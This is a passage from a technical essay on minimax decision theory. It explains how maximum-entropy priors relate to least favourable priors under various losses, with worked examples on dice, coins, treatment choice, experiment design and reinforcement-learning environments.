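Under log loss, the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy. If the task is to guess a number under squared-error loss, the best guess is the mean, and the generalised entropy is the variance.

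The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is another score for probability forecasts. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. The best forecast under P is again P itself, and the generalised entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)², which is the logical entropy that Ellerman studies.

Under zero-one loss, the decision maker names one outcome and loses 1 if it is wrong. The best guess is the most probable outcome, so the generalised entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. With two outcomes and no constraint, the entropies for log loss, Brier loss and zero-one loss are all highest at fifty-fifty. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they are 0.325 nats for log loss, 0.18 for Brier loss and 0.1 for zero-one loss.

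Under a constraint, the most uncertain distribution can depend on which of them is used. These are the results for the die with a mean of 4.5.

| Loss | Most uncertain distribution, faces 1 to 6 | Value of the game | Minimax act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347 | 1.614 | Announce that distribution |
| Brier score | 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310 | 0.776 | Announce that distribution |
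| Zero-one loss | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | Guess 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

The equal-steps forecast is thus the minimax choice for someone whose loss is the Brier score. Its expected score is 0.776 whichever distribution with a mean of 4.5 is true, whereas Jaynes's forecast can score as badly as 0.823, when the die shows only 4 and 5. In this setting, the choice between Shannon entropy and logical entropy as the measure of spread depends on what the forecast is for. Maximizing logical entropy creates dependence between two unconnected dice, which counts against it as a general rule of inference, but that dependence is part of the best worst-case forecast when the Brier score is applied to the pair.

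A minimax forecast is not always an equaliser. If the mean of the die is above 4⅔, the equal-steps formula gives face 1 a negative probability, so the minimax forecast gives that face zero probability. With a mean of 5, the Brier-minimax forecast for faces 1 to 6 is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4. Its expected score is 0.70 if the die never shows a 1, but only 0.66 if the die shows 1 a fifth of the time and 6 otherwise. The guarantee still holds because any chance of a 1 lowers the expected score, so it never exceeds 0.70.

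Generalised entropy also depends on the benchmark against which one measures losses. In the first section's example of acts A and B, switching from losses to regrets moves the peak of generalised entropy from a prior with zero Shannon entropy, which puts all its probability on environment 2, to the nearly uniform prior.

Jaynes's reference measure for continuous quantities is a benchmark of this kind. Topsøe found that average code length is infinite for a continuous quantity, so he had the observer maximize the guaranteed improvement over a fixed reference code. If the KL divergences from the reference distribution are finite, the solution is the allowed distribution with the smallest divergence, or the limit of distributions whose divergences approach the lower bound if none attains it. With no constraint, the best choice is the reference itself and the guaranteed improvement is zero. So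 the game gives the reference measure a meaning but doesn't help anyone choose between length and volume in the cube factory problem.

### Conditions for the general theorem

The proof for a known mean relied on an equaliser, but a weaker property is enough. A saddle point is a pair, consisting of a distribution P* in Γ and an act a*, such that neither player can gain by changing their own move. In other words, a* is a Bayes act against P*, and no distribution in Γ makes a* lose more than P* does. For any P in Γ,

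H(P) ≤ L(P, a*) ≤ L(P*, a*) = H(P*),

so P* has the most generalised entropy. No act can guarantee a loss below H(P*), since none can do better against P*, and a* does guarantee H(P*). The game has a value, and a* is minimax.

Grünwald and Dawid prove that a saddle point exists if there are finitely many outcomes and acts, all losses are finite, the decision maker may randomise, and Γ is convex and closed. Infinitely many outcomes require further conditions, which prevent probability from escaping towards infinity. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) proves a version in which the unknown may be a quantum state. It requires both players to choose from convex, compact sets, and the loss to be continuous, linear in Nature's choice and convex in the decision maker's.

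The maximum-entropy distribution may not be the minimax choice if Γ, the set of possible distributions, is not convex. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.6. The 0.6 coin has more Shannon entropy, 0.673 nats against 0.325, but a forecaster who announces 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.876 if the chance is really 0.1. Announcing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 either way, which is the best possible guarantee. Topsøe gives a more extreme case, in which every distribution in Γ makes one outcome certain. Every member has zero entropy, but a forecaster who doesn't know which outcome is certain cannot guarantee zero loss.

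The remedy is to add all mixtures to Γ before maximising entropy. This does not change any act's worst-case expected loss, because expected loss is linear in P, so a mixture cannot be worse than its worst component. For the coin, the enlarged set contains every chance from 0.1 to 0.6, and its maximum-entropy member is 0.5. Maximising entropy over the original set is therefore a mistake if the aim is to protect against its worst member.

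Topsøe discusses a system, studied earlier by Ingarden and Urbanik, with infinitely many states, where state i has energy log(i + 2) + 3 log log(i + 2). If the known mean energy is above about 2.99, no distribution in Γ has the largest entropy. Distributions that put ever smaller probabilities on ever higher energies can approach the upper limit, but none reaches it. The game still has a value, and the observer still has a unique optimal code, so the minimax forecast exists. This forecast is the distribution that corresponds to the code. Its mean energy is about 2.99, so it violates the constraint and lies outside Γ.

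According to *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025), it is well known that being able to randomise usually helps a minimax decision maker. Forecasters scored by log loss or the Brier score don't need to randomise, because announcing the average of two forecasts is at least as good as tossing a coin to choose between them. Two guesses about which face a die will show can't be averaged in this way, so randomising can help there.

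With a mean of 4.5 and zero-one loss, any fixed guess can be wrong all the time. For example, a guess of 3 or 6 is always wrong if the die shows only 4 and 5. But Nature cannot choose a distribution that makes every guess wrong more than three quarters of the time. Without randomisation, there is a gap between 0.75 and 1, and so no saddle point. The random guess in the table closes this gap. It gives each face n from 3 to 6 a probability of (n − 2)/10 and gives faces 1 and 2 zero, which is at least what the formula would give them. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at least (4.5 − 2)/10 = 0.25 under every distribution with a mean of 4.5.

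Finding the maximum-entropy distribution does not fully determine the minimax guess here. The minimax guess must be a Bayes act against that distribution, which limits it to faces 3 to 6, but every mixture of those four guesses is a Bayes act. If the decision maker copies Nature and guesses each of the four with probability 0.25, the guess is wrong 84 percent of the time against a die that shows 2 with probability 0.375 and 6 otherwise. Always guessing 6, the best guess under Jaynes's distribution, is worse still, since the die may never show a 6.

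The shape of the entropy function explains the difference between these losses. Plotted against P, each act's expected loss is a straight line (a flat surface with more than two outcomes), and the generalised entropy at each P is the height of the lowest one. If the entropy is smooth at its maximum, only a line with the same slope can touch it there, and the corresponding Bayes act is minimax. Under zero-one loss, the entropy can have a corner at its maximum, where many lines with different slopes meet. The corresponding acts all have the same expected loss under the maximum-entropy distribution, but only some of them avoid a higher expected loss when Nature chooses a different distribution.

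### A uniform prior that is not least favourable

So far Γ has been a set of distributions over outcomes. The theorem also applies when the unknown is an environment, the loss is regret and Γ contains every prior over environments. The generalised entropy of a prior is then the expected regret of its Bayes act, so the prior with the highest generalised entropy is the least favourable one. Since Γ imposes no constraint, the prior with the highest Shannon entropy is the uniform one, which need not be the least favourable.

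Suppose act C has a regret of 0 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2, while act D has regrets of 1 and 0. If p is the prior probability of environment 1, C has an expected regret of 4(1 − p) and D of p. The generalised entropy is

H(p) = min{4(1 − p), p},

which rises until p = 0.8 and then falls. The least favourable prior is therefore (0.8, 0.2), and the value of the game is 0.8. Nature gives the second environment little weight because its threat is already large. The Shannon entropy of this prior is only 0.72 in base 2, compared with 1 for the uniform prior.

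| Policy | Regret in environment 1 | Regret in environment 2 | Expected regret, uniform prior | Expected regret, prior (0.8, 0.2) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Always D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C with probability 0.2, otherwise D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Bayes act under the uniform prior is D, with a worst-case regret of 1. The minimax mixture reduces that to 0.8. The lines for C and D again form a corner. As p increases, C's line falls with a slope of 4 and D's rises with a slope of 1, so only the mixture with weight 0.2 on C and 0.8 on D has a flat line.

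The improvement is modest and has a price. Under the uniform prior, the mixture raises expected regret from 0.5 to 0.8 in return for a reduction of 0.2 in the worst case, so someone who puts much trust in that prior has little reason to switch. The mixture was a much better bargain in the example of A and B, although the least favourable prior there was almost uniform. What matters is how close the two regrets are to each other. With two environments and two acts, each best in one of them, let a and b be the regrets of choosing the wrong act. The worst-case regret of the uniform prior's Bayes act is then

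1 + min(a, b)/max(a, b)

times the value of the game. The factor is 1.25 for regrets of 4 and 1, and 1.9 for regrets of 10 and 9. It never exceeds 2.

That ceiling disappears when there are more environments. Suppose there are 100, and one act has a regret of 50 in the first environment and 0 in the others, while a second act has a regret of 0 in the first and 1 in the others. Under the uniform prior, their expected regrets are 0.5 and 0.99, so a Bayesian chooses the first act, which has a worst-case regret of 50. Randomizing between the two, with probability 50/51 on the second act, would keep expected regret at about 0.98 in every environment. The uniform prior favors the first act because it gives the environment where that act does badly a weight of only 1/100, and that weight depends only on how many environments the analyst has listed.

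The uniform prior is least favourable if the problem stays the same when the states are relabelled in any way, as in guessing an outcome under zero-one loss with no constraint. Relabelling then leaves a prior's generalised entropy unchanged. Averaging the prior over all possible relabellings gives the uniform prior, and because generalised entropy is concave, the uniform prior's entropy is at least as high as the original's. This justifies the principle of indifference for a minimax decision maker when the consequences are symmetric, which ignorance about the true state does not guarantee.

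### If the truth lies outside the set

The minimax guarantee covers only the distributions in Γ. For the die, Jaynes's forecast has an expected log loss of 1.614 + 0.371(4.5 − m) if the true mean is m. The loss falls as m rises, so the same forecast is also minimax for someone who knows only that the mean is at least 4.5. But if the reported average was a mistake and the die is fair, the expected loss is 1.985, compared with 1.792 for the uniform forecast.

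Farnia and Tse's *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) uses generalised entropy to design methods that predict a label from a set of features. Γ contains joint distributions of features and labels in which the features have exactly the frequencies found in the training data. Log loss and squared error then yield well-known regression models. Zero-one loss yields a new linear classifier, the maximum entropy machine, which in the paper's experiments could outperform other linear classifiers such as the support vector machine.

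*Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) states that if Γ contains the true distribution, the maximum entropy is an upper bound on the expected loss of the minimax act. But *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) notes that sets like the one Farnia and Tse used never contain the true distribution when the training sample is finite, because they give every training example equal weight and leave no probability for features that the sample missed. Farnia and Tse's experiments suggest that the classifier may still work well, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold under the true distribution. A larger set that allowed for sampling error could restore the guarantee, but the worst-case loss would be higher.

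Even with a correct Γ, the theorem supports maximum entropy only for someone who already accepts the minimax criterion. Grünwald and Dawid say that they intend neither to advocate nor to criticise either approach, and that minimax methods have problems of their own. They quote a referee's remark that they did not resolve the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning but "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality." The conflict arises because new information starts a new game. When the owner of the three-sided die learns that its mean is 2.5, a smaller set replaces the original Γ, and Nature may choose any distribution in that set, whatever it chose before. A Bayesian who conditions, however, keeps the same prior throughout.

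## Worst-case priors when data will be observed

In the example of acts C and D, the decision maker had to choose without data. C has a regret of 4 in environment 2, D has a regret of 1 in environment 1, and the least favourable prior gives environment 1 a probability of 0.8. Suppose the decision maker can first run a free test that identifies the environment correctly 90 percent of the time, then choose C if the test indicates environment 1 and D if it indicates environment 2. This policy has an expected regret of 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2. Under the old prior, it would reduce expected regret from 0.8 to 0.16.

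Nature can do better by changing the prior. If p is the probability of environment 1, following the test has expected regret 0.1p + 0.4(1 − p), and always choosing D has expected regret p. The two are equal at p = 4/13, where the expected regret is about 0.31. The least favourable prior has therefore moved from 0.8 to 0.31, on the other side of the uniform prior, although the environments, acts and regrets have not changed. When the decision maker will observe data, uncertainty hurts only to the extent that the data fail to remove it, so Nature needs a prior that makes the environment both uncertain and hard to learn.

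### Estimating a proportion

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of heads. Someone will see n tosses, announce an estimate d, and lose (d − θ)². Consider the Beta(α, α) priors, whose densities are proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(α−1). The uniform prior has α = 1, and a larger α concentrates the prior around 1/2. After s heads, the Bayes estimate is

(s + α)/(n + 2α),

which is the proportion of heads after adding α imaginary heads and α imaginary tails to the record.

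The expected loss of this estimate, usually called its risk, is its variance plus its squared bias. The variance is nθ(1 − θ)/(n + 2α)² and the bias is α(1 − 2θ)/(n + 2α), so the risk is

R(θ) = [α² + (n − 4α²) θ(1 − θ)] / (n + 2α)².

If α = √n/2, the term containing θ vanishes and the risk is the same for every coin. The estimate is then both an equaliser and a Bayes policy, so it is minimax, and Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is least favourable. The minimax risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²). Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found this estimator in 1950. They also found a minimax estimator for the difference between two proportions when the samples are the same size, according to *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012). *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) uses the same method to derive a minimax estimate of how common a gene variant is. Since n people carry 2n copies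 of the gene, √(2n)/2 replaces √n/2.

The risk averaged over the prior shows what Nature is trading off. Tao (2026), in *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling*, gives a formula for it that factorises as

1/(4(2α + 1)) × 2α/(n + 2α).

The first factor is the variance of θ before any data, and the second is the share of that variance that remains, on average, after n tosses. A small α makes the first factor large because extreme coins are likely, but a few tosses are enough to identify an extreme coin, so the second factor is small. When α is large, the tosses add little to the prior and most of the variance remains, but the variance was small to begin with. The product is largest at α = √n/2.

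| Tosses | Least favourable Beta prior | Standard deviation of θ | Minimax risk | Worst-case risk under the uniform prior's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ is 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each (limit as α falls to 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.111 |
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 0.29 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 | 0.00207 | 0.00240 |
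| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | 0.0000245 | 0.0000250 |

The uniform prior is least favourable only at n = 4. With fewer tosses, the least favourable prior puts more weight on heavily biased coins, and with more tosses it puts more weight on nearly fair ones, whose tosses are the noisiest. The least favourable prior therefore depends on the sample size, whereas a prior that described someone's beliefs about the coin normally would not.

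At n = 100, the minimax estimate lowers the worst-case risk by about 14 percent, but it does worse than the uniform prior's estimate whenever θ is below about 0.31 or above about 0.69. For a coin with θ = 0.02, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.7 percentage points for the uniform prior's estimate and 4.5 points for the minimax estimate. After 2 heads in 100 tosses, the uniform prior's estimate is 2.9 percent and the minimax estimate, which adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails, is 6.4 percent. Averaged over the uniform prior, the minimax estimate's risk is 26 percent higher. Most people would do better with the uniform prior here, unless the true chance is likely to be near 1/2.

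The result also depends on the loss function. Squared error treats a mistake of 0.01 as equally serious at θ = 0.5 and at θ = 0.02. If we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), mistakes about rare events count for more, and the uniform prior's Bayes estimate is the proportion s/n. This estimate is unbiased with variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so its risk is 1/n for every coin, which makes the uniform prior least favourable for every sample size. Most losses don't give such a simple answer. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) studies the same coin with a loss based on a measure of overlap between distributions, and finds that the least favourable priors "are not elegant, and require numerical optimization".

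### Log loss and the redundancy-capacity theorem

The forecaster could instead announce probabilities for the tosses, rather than an estimate of θ, and be scored by log loss. Forecasting each toss in turn, using any updating rule, amounts to assigning a probability to every sequence of n tosses. If Q is this distribution over sequences and P_θ is the distribution for someone who knows θ, the forecaster's expected regret is the KL divergence of Q from P_θ, written KL(P_θ, Q).

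If θ has a prior π, the sequences follow the average of the P_θ weighted by π, which we can call P_π. The forecaster's regret, averaged over the prior, splits into two parts:

Σ π(θ) KL(P_θ, Q) = I(θ; X) + KL(P_π, Q).

I(θ; X) is the mutual information between the parameter and the data. The forecaster has no control over it, but can eliminate the other part by announcing Q = P_π, which is what a Bayesian with prior π does. The Bayesian's expected regret is therefore the mutual information, and Nature wants the prior that makes it as large as possible. The redundancy-capacity theorem states that this is also the smallest regret that the forecaster can guarantee:

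min over Q of max over θ of KL(P_θ, Q) = max over π of I(θ; X).

"Redundancy" is the extra length of a code designed without knowing θ. "Capacity" is the most information that a noisy channel can carry per use. Here, the parameter is the message and the tosses are the received signal. The theorem dates from the 1970s, and Grünwald and Dawid prove a version of it using their general minimax theorem.

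This theorem explains why maximising entropy over outcomes can give a prior that is useless to Nature. Mutual information measures only the uncertainty about outcomes that knowing the parameter would remove. For the coin, the maximum-entropy prior puts all its probability on θ = 1/2, so knowing θ gives no advantage in predicting the tosses and the regret is zero.

With a single toss, the least favourable prior gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails. The forecaster's best prediction is a 50% chance of heads, and its log loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats higher than if the forecaster knew the coin. With two tosses, the least favourable prior gives 15/34 to each of these extreme coins and 2/17 to a fair one, and the minimax regret is log(17/8) ≈ 0.754 nats. No other coin produces a higher regret against the forecast based on this prior.

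As n grows, these priors fill in and approach Jeffreys' prior, which has a density proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is now the Fisher information. The reason lies in an approximation for the regret of a Bayesian forecaster with a smooth prior density π(θ), when the parameter is a single number and the sample is large:

regret at θ ≈ ½ log(n/2πe) + ½ log I(θ) − log π(θ),

where π in the first term is the number 3.14. The middle term is large where the data can distinguish θ sharply from its neighbours, and the last is large where the prior gave θ little weight. If the prior density is proportional to √I(θ), the changes in these two terms cancel and the regret is the same for all θ. Jeffreys' prior is then approximately an equaliser and a Bayes policy at once. Barron and Clarke (1995), in *Jeffreys' prior is asymptotically least favorable under entropy risk*, established the result that the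 title states, "entropy risk" being the KL divergence used here.

The table gives the approximate regrets, in nats, for 1,000 tosses.

| True coin | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| θ = 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| θ = 1, always heads | 6.9 | 4.0 |

The last row is easy to check. A forecaster who knows that the coin always lands heads has no loss. The uniform prior gives 1,000 heads in a row a probability of 1/1,001, so its loss is log 1,001 ≈ 6.9. Jeffreys' prior gives this sequence a probability of about 1/√(1,000π), or 1 in 56, so its loss is 4.0. The uniform prior does slightly better when the probability of heads is between about 0.11 and 0.89, so Jeffreys' prior mainly protects against a nearly deterministic coin. Log loss pushes the least favourable prior towards 0 and 1, whereas squared error pushed it towards 1/2 for the same coin and the same tosses.

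Jeffreys' prior is still not exactly minimax. Its regret is about 3.2 for coins well inside the interval but 4.0 at the two ends. The approximation above fails at the ends because it assumes a bell-shaped likelihood around the true θ, and at θ = 1 half of the bell is missing. As n grows, the difference in regret approaches ½ + ½ log 2 ≈ 0.85 nats. A forecaster can reduce it by moving some of the prior to the ends. Giving 2 percent to θ = 0, 2 percent to θ = 1 and 96 percent to Jeffreys' prior lowers the regret for 1,000 heads from 4.03 to 3.29 and raises it by at most 0.04 for any other sequence.

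Jeffreys' prior gives so little weight to coins whose probability of heads is within about 1/n of 0 or 1 that their higher regret hardly changes the average regret, which approaches the largest value any prior can give. So a prior can be least favourable in the limit even though its Bayes forecast is not minimax in the limit.

### Priors on a few points

The log-loss priors for one and two tosses put all their weight on two or three coins. This is common when the parameter is continuous. At a saddle point, the prior puts weight only on parameter values where the minimax policy's risk is highest, since moving weight there from anywhere else would increase the average risk. In many problems, the risk is a smooth function, such as a polynomial, and unless it is constant, it reaches its maximum at only a few points. The least favourable prior can then use only those points. Grünwald and Dawid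 say that the least favourable prior under log loss is typically discrete for this reason, although in regular problems it approaches Jeffreys' smooth prior as the sample grows.

Even if the risk is constant, as with squared error for the coin, a prior on a few points can give as high a Bayes risk as a smooth one. The Bayes estimate after s heads is a ratio of two averages over the prior, one of θ^(s+1)(1 − θ)^(n−s) and the other of θ^s(1 − θ)^(n−s). These polynomials have degree at most n + 1, so two priors with the same averages of θ, θ², …, θ^(n+1) lead to the same estimates and the same Bayes risk. At n = 4, the uniform prior has the same first five averages as a prior that gives probabilities of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18 to coins with θ = 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887. Both priors are least favourable, so high entropy is not the reason the uniform prior is least favourable in this case, the only one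 where it is.

A standard example is the bounded normal mean. Someone observes X, which equals an unknown θ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and estimates θ under squared error, knowing that θ lies between −m and m. George Casella and William Strawderman showed in 1981 that if m is at most about 1.06, the least favourable prior puts probability 1/2 on each end of the interval. The Bayes estimate is then m tanh(mX), which moves smoothly from −m to m as X increases. A single noisy observation can't reliably tell the ends of such a short interval apart, so the expected error is largest when the possible values of θ are as far apart as possible. In a longer interval, the data separate the ends easily, and the least favourable prior also puts probability on points between them. Peter Bickel showed the same year that for very long intervals the prior approaches a smooth density that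 is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends, so it isn't uniform either.

For m = 1, the minimax estimate has a worst-case risk of about 0.45. The Bayes estimate under a uniform prior on the interval has a risk of about 0.62 when θ is at either end, but only about 0.07 at θ = 0, where the minimax estimate has a risk of about 0.39. Improving the worst case raises the risk elsewhere much more here than it did in the coin problem, because the minimax estimate is designed for someone who thinks that θ is at one end or the other.

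Treatment choice, where an experiment informs the decision to adopt a new treatment, leads to a two-point prior with a milder influence on the decision. Suppose the experiment gives an estimate Z of the treatment's benefit, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and the decision maker adopts the treatment if Z is positive. If the true effect has size t, the expected regret is t times the chance of getting its sign wrong, or t Φ(−t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Mistakes do little harm when the effect is tiny and are rare when it is huge, so the expected regret peaks in between, at t ≈ 0.75σ, where the probability of a mistake is about 23 percent and the expected regret is 0.17σ. The least favourable prior gives probability 1/2 each to effects of 0.75σ and −0.75σ.

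A uniform prior on any interval centred on zero is not least favourable in this problem, but by symmetry its Bayes policy is still the minimax policy of adopting the treatment if Z is positive. The uniform prior cannot provide the guarantee of 0.17σ, which comes from the theory of least favourable priors.

Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, extend this to many groups of users, each with its own effect and its own noisy estimate. They prove that the worst-case average regret is the same for a million groups as for one, and that adopting the treatment wherever the estimate is positive is still minimax. One worst-case prior gives each group an effect of 0.75σ or −0.75σ independently at random, so one group's results provide no information about another's effect. They also show that if similar groups have similar effects, averaging over neighbouring groups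 drives regret to zero as the number of groups grows. In two large experiments at Netflix, policies of this kind could do better than treating everyone alike. Anyone who has reason to expect similar groups to have similar effects therefore has reason to rule out the worst-case prior, which makes the effects independent.

With several treatments to compare, the uniform prior can lead to the wrong policy. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, studies how to select one of J treatments, or arms, after a trial. Joo proves that there is a least favourable prior with exactly J points, and that a different arm is best at each point. This makes the minimax policy practical to compute, because one only has to search for J points and their probabilities. Under a flat prior, the best estimate of each arm's mean is its observed mean, so a Bayesian picks the arm with the highest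 observed mean. If there are three or more arms and some have noisier results than others, this choice is no longer minimax. The minimax policy requires stronger evidence to select a noisy arm, because its high score is more likely to be luck.

### Dependence between unknowns

Maximum entropy makes unknowns independent unless the available information links them, which Shore and Johnson considered an advantage. However, linking them often increases the decision maker's expected loss.

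Suppose a manager must decide whether to order spare parts for two machines before finding out whether they work. Ordering has a regret of 1 if both machines work, and not ordering has a regret of 1 if both are broken. If exactly one is broken, the two choices are equally good. The worst prior gives probability 1/2 to both working and 1/2 to both being broken, so the expected regret is 1/2 whatever the manager chooses. If the prior must treat the machines as independent, the worst one gives each a 1/2 chance of being broken. This prior is uniform over the four possibilities, and its expected regret is 1/4 because the choice makes no difference half of the time. Searching only among independent priors would therefore underestimate the worst-case expected regret by half.

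Tao gives an example from survey sampling. A researcher wants to estimate the proportion p of people who would answer yes to a question, and can contact them through two channels. An attempt costs 1 through the first channel and 2 through the second, whether or not anyone responds, and the budget is 5. One channel almost always gets a response and the other almost never does, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. The least favourable prior Tao finds has ten points, with five values of p for each possible working channel, and the probabilities of the five values depend on which channel works.

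Tao proves that no prior that makes p independent of the channels can be least favourable. The minimax estimate of p depends partly on which attempts got a response, so it can differ between two records that each contain a single "no" obtained through different channels. Under an independent prior, response rates carry no information about p, so a Bayesian would give the same estimate after both records. The margin Tao proves is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ on a minimax risk of 0.043, so an independent prior may be good enough in practice. If the costs are equal, an independent prior is exactly least favourable, with a Beta distribution (or its two-point limit) for p. The independence assumption is thus sometimes harmless and sometimes badly wrong, as with the machines, and telling which requires analysing the losses.

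### Choosing the experiment

In one-shot experiment design, the decision maker chooses which data to collect, sees them and then acts. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a sequential version of this problem and cite Grünwald and Dawid for the finding that maximum-entropy priors are not generally the worst case in it.

What Grünwald and Dawid prove is somewhat more abstract. They consider a parameter θ, a future outcome X that depends on it, and any loss for acting before X is known. When losses are replaced by regrets, the generalised entropy of a prior becomes

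H(P_π) − Σ π(θ) H(P_θ),

where H is the generalised entropy of the original problem. This is the expected value of information, the average amount by which learning θ would reduce the loss. Under log loss it is the mutual information. They prove that, under certain conditions, the game has a value equal to the largest attainable expected value of information. The Shannon entropy of the prior appears nowhere in this result, so there is no general reason for the maximum-entropy prior to be the worst. But the observed data do not enter their analysis directly, and they refer to earlier work by Dawid and Paola Sebastiani for applications to design.

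We can use acts C and D as an example. We call the test with 90 percent accuracy S. A second test, T, always detects environment 2, but wrongly indicates environment 2 in 30 percent of cases when the environment is 1. Following T has an expected regret of 0.3 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. If we count each combination of a test and a way of responding to it as one act, the problem becomes an ordinary game with finitely many acts.

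| Data available | Least favourable probability of environment 1 | Value of the game | Worst-case regret of the uniform prior's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Test S | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Test T | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| S or T, but not both | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

In the last row, a Bayesian with a uniform prior always runs T. The minimax policy tosses a fair coin to choose between S and T, then follows the test's result. Its regret is 0.2 in both environments, less than either test can guarantee alone, because S is weak where T is strong. The worst prior against someone who can choose the test differs from the worst prior for either test alone, whereas the maximum-entropy prior is 0.5 throughout.

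In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) solve a realistic problem of this type, in which an experimenter must decide how to assign n people to treatment or control and how to estimate the treatment's average effect on a yes-or-no outcome. The minimax solution is to toss a fair coin for each person and to shrink the usual estimate towards zero, by an amount that comes from a least favourable prior on a finite set of possibilities. The minimax estimator is unique, though more than one prior may lead to it. With 100 people, the more familiar method of treating exactly half of them and comparing the two groups' averages has a worst-case risk about 40 percent higher than the minimax solution. The advantage disappears in very large experiments, where both methods have a worst-case risk of about 1/n.

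The least favourable prior can also depend on the cost of data, as it does in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026). A researcher has an estimate of a policy's effect and can recommend the policy, reject it or pay for a second study, whose cost is included in the regret. If a second study is too expensive, the minimax rule is again to adopt any policy with a positive estimate. Otherwise, the researcher should act at once on clear results and pay for more data when the estimate is close to zero. Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculate the highest cost at which a second study is worthwhile for each of 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median is about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. At a cost of $500,000, only three programmes warrant another study.

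## Worst-case priors over unknown environments

In the previous section, the decision maker ran at most one experiment before acting. A reinforcement-learning agent experiments and acts at the same time, because each action earns a reward and provides information about the environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat this as a game in which nature picks a prior over MDPs and the agent picks an adaptive policy, each without seeing the other's choice. The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and acts for a fixed number of steps T.

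Even tiny problems have a huge number of adaptive policies. With two states, two actions, a known starting state and five steps, the agent may have to choose an action after any of 31 state sequences. There are therefore 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, deterministic adaptive policies, compared with only 4 deterministic memoryless ones.

### Trying an unfamiliar action

Suppose A is a familiar action that always earns 0, and B is an untried action that earns −9 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. For a single step, the regrets are the same as in the first section, with 0 and 10 for A and 9 and 0 for B. If the agent chooses T times, trying B once reveals the environment, so only two deterministic policies are worth considering. One is to use A throughout, which has a regret of 0 in environment 1 and 10T in environment 2. The other is to try B first and then keep the better action, which has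 regrets of 9 and 0. Trying B later has the same regret in environment 1 and more in environment 2.

If the game's payoff were total reward, Nature would put all its weight on environment 1, where no policy can earn more than 0. The agent's best reply would be never to try B, giving up a possible gain of 1,000 over 100 steps to avoid a single loss of 9. The environments without any reward described in the first section are a more extreme case, and they are why Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret.

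If p is the probability of environment 1, the two policies have Bayesian regrets of 10T(1 − p) and 9p. These are equal at p = 10T/(10T + 9), which is the least favourable prior.

| Steps | Least favourable probability of environment 1 | Value of the game | Worst-case regret of the uniform prior's Bayes policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 4.74 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 8.26 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.991 | 8.92 | 9 |

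Nature makes it more likely that trying B is a waste when the agent has longer to act. A Bayesian with a uniform prior always tries B immediately. With 100 steps, this policy's worst-case regret is within 1 percent of the value of the game, although the uniform prior is far from the least favourable one. The uniform prior does little harm here because testing B once loses little reward compared with what it might gain.

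### Regret against two oracles

Bayesian regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the true MDP. No agent could match this oracle without luck. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider an oracle that knows only the prior from which Nature draws the MDP, so it can do no better than follow the Bayes policy. They call the difference in expected reward between this second oracle and the agent the "Bayes-optimal regret", though "shortfall" is shorter and harder to confuse with Bayesian regret.

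Let U(δ, μ) be the expected total reward of policy δ in MDP μ, let U*(μ) be the highest that any policy can achieve there, and let δ_β be the Bayes policy for prior β. Adding and subtracting the reward of δ_β splits the Bayesian regret of δ into two parts:

Σ β(μ) [U*(μ) − U(δ, μ)] = Σ β(μ) [U*(μ) − U(δ_β, μ)] + Σ β(μ) [U(δ_β, μ) − U(δ, μ)].

The first sum on the right is the Bayesian regret of the Bayes policy, which is the expected utility lost because the MDP is unknown. The second is the shortfall of δ. Neither can be negative, so the shortfall never exceeds the Bayesian regret of δ. Under log loss, the same split gave the mutual information plus a KL divergence that the forecaster could eliminate.

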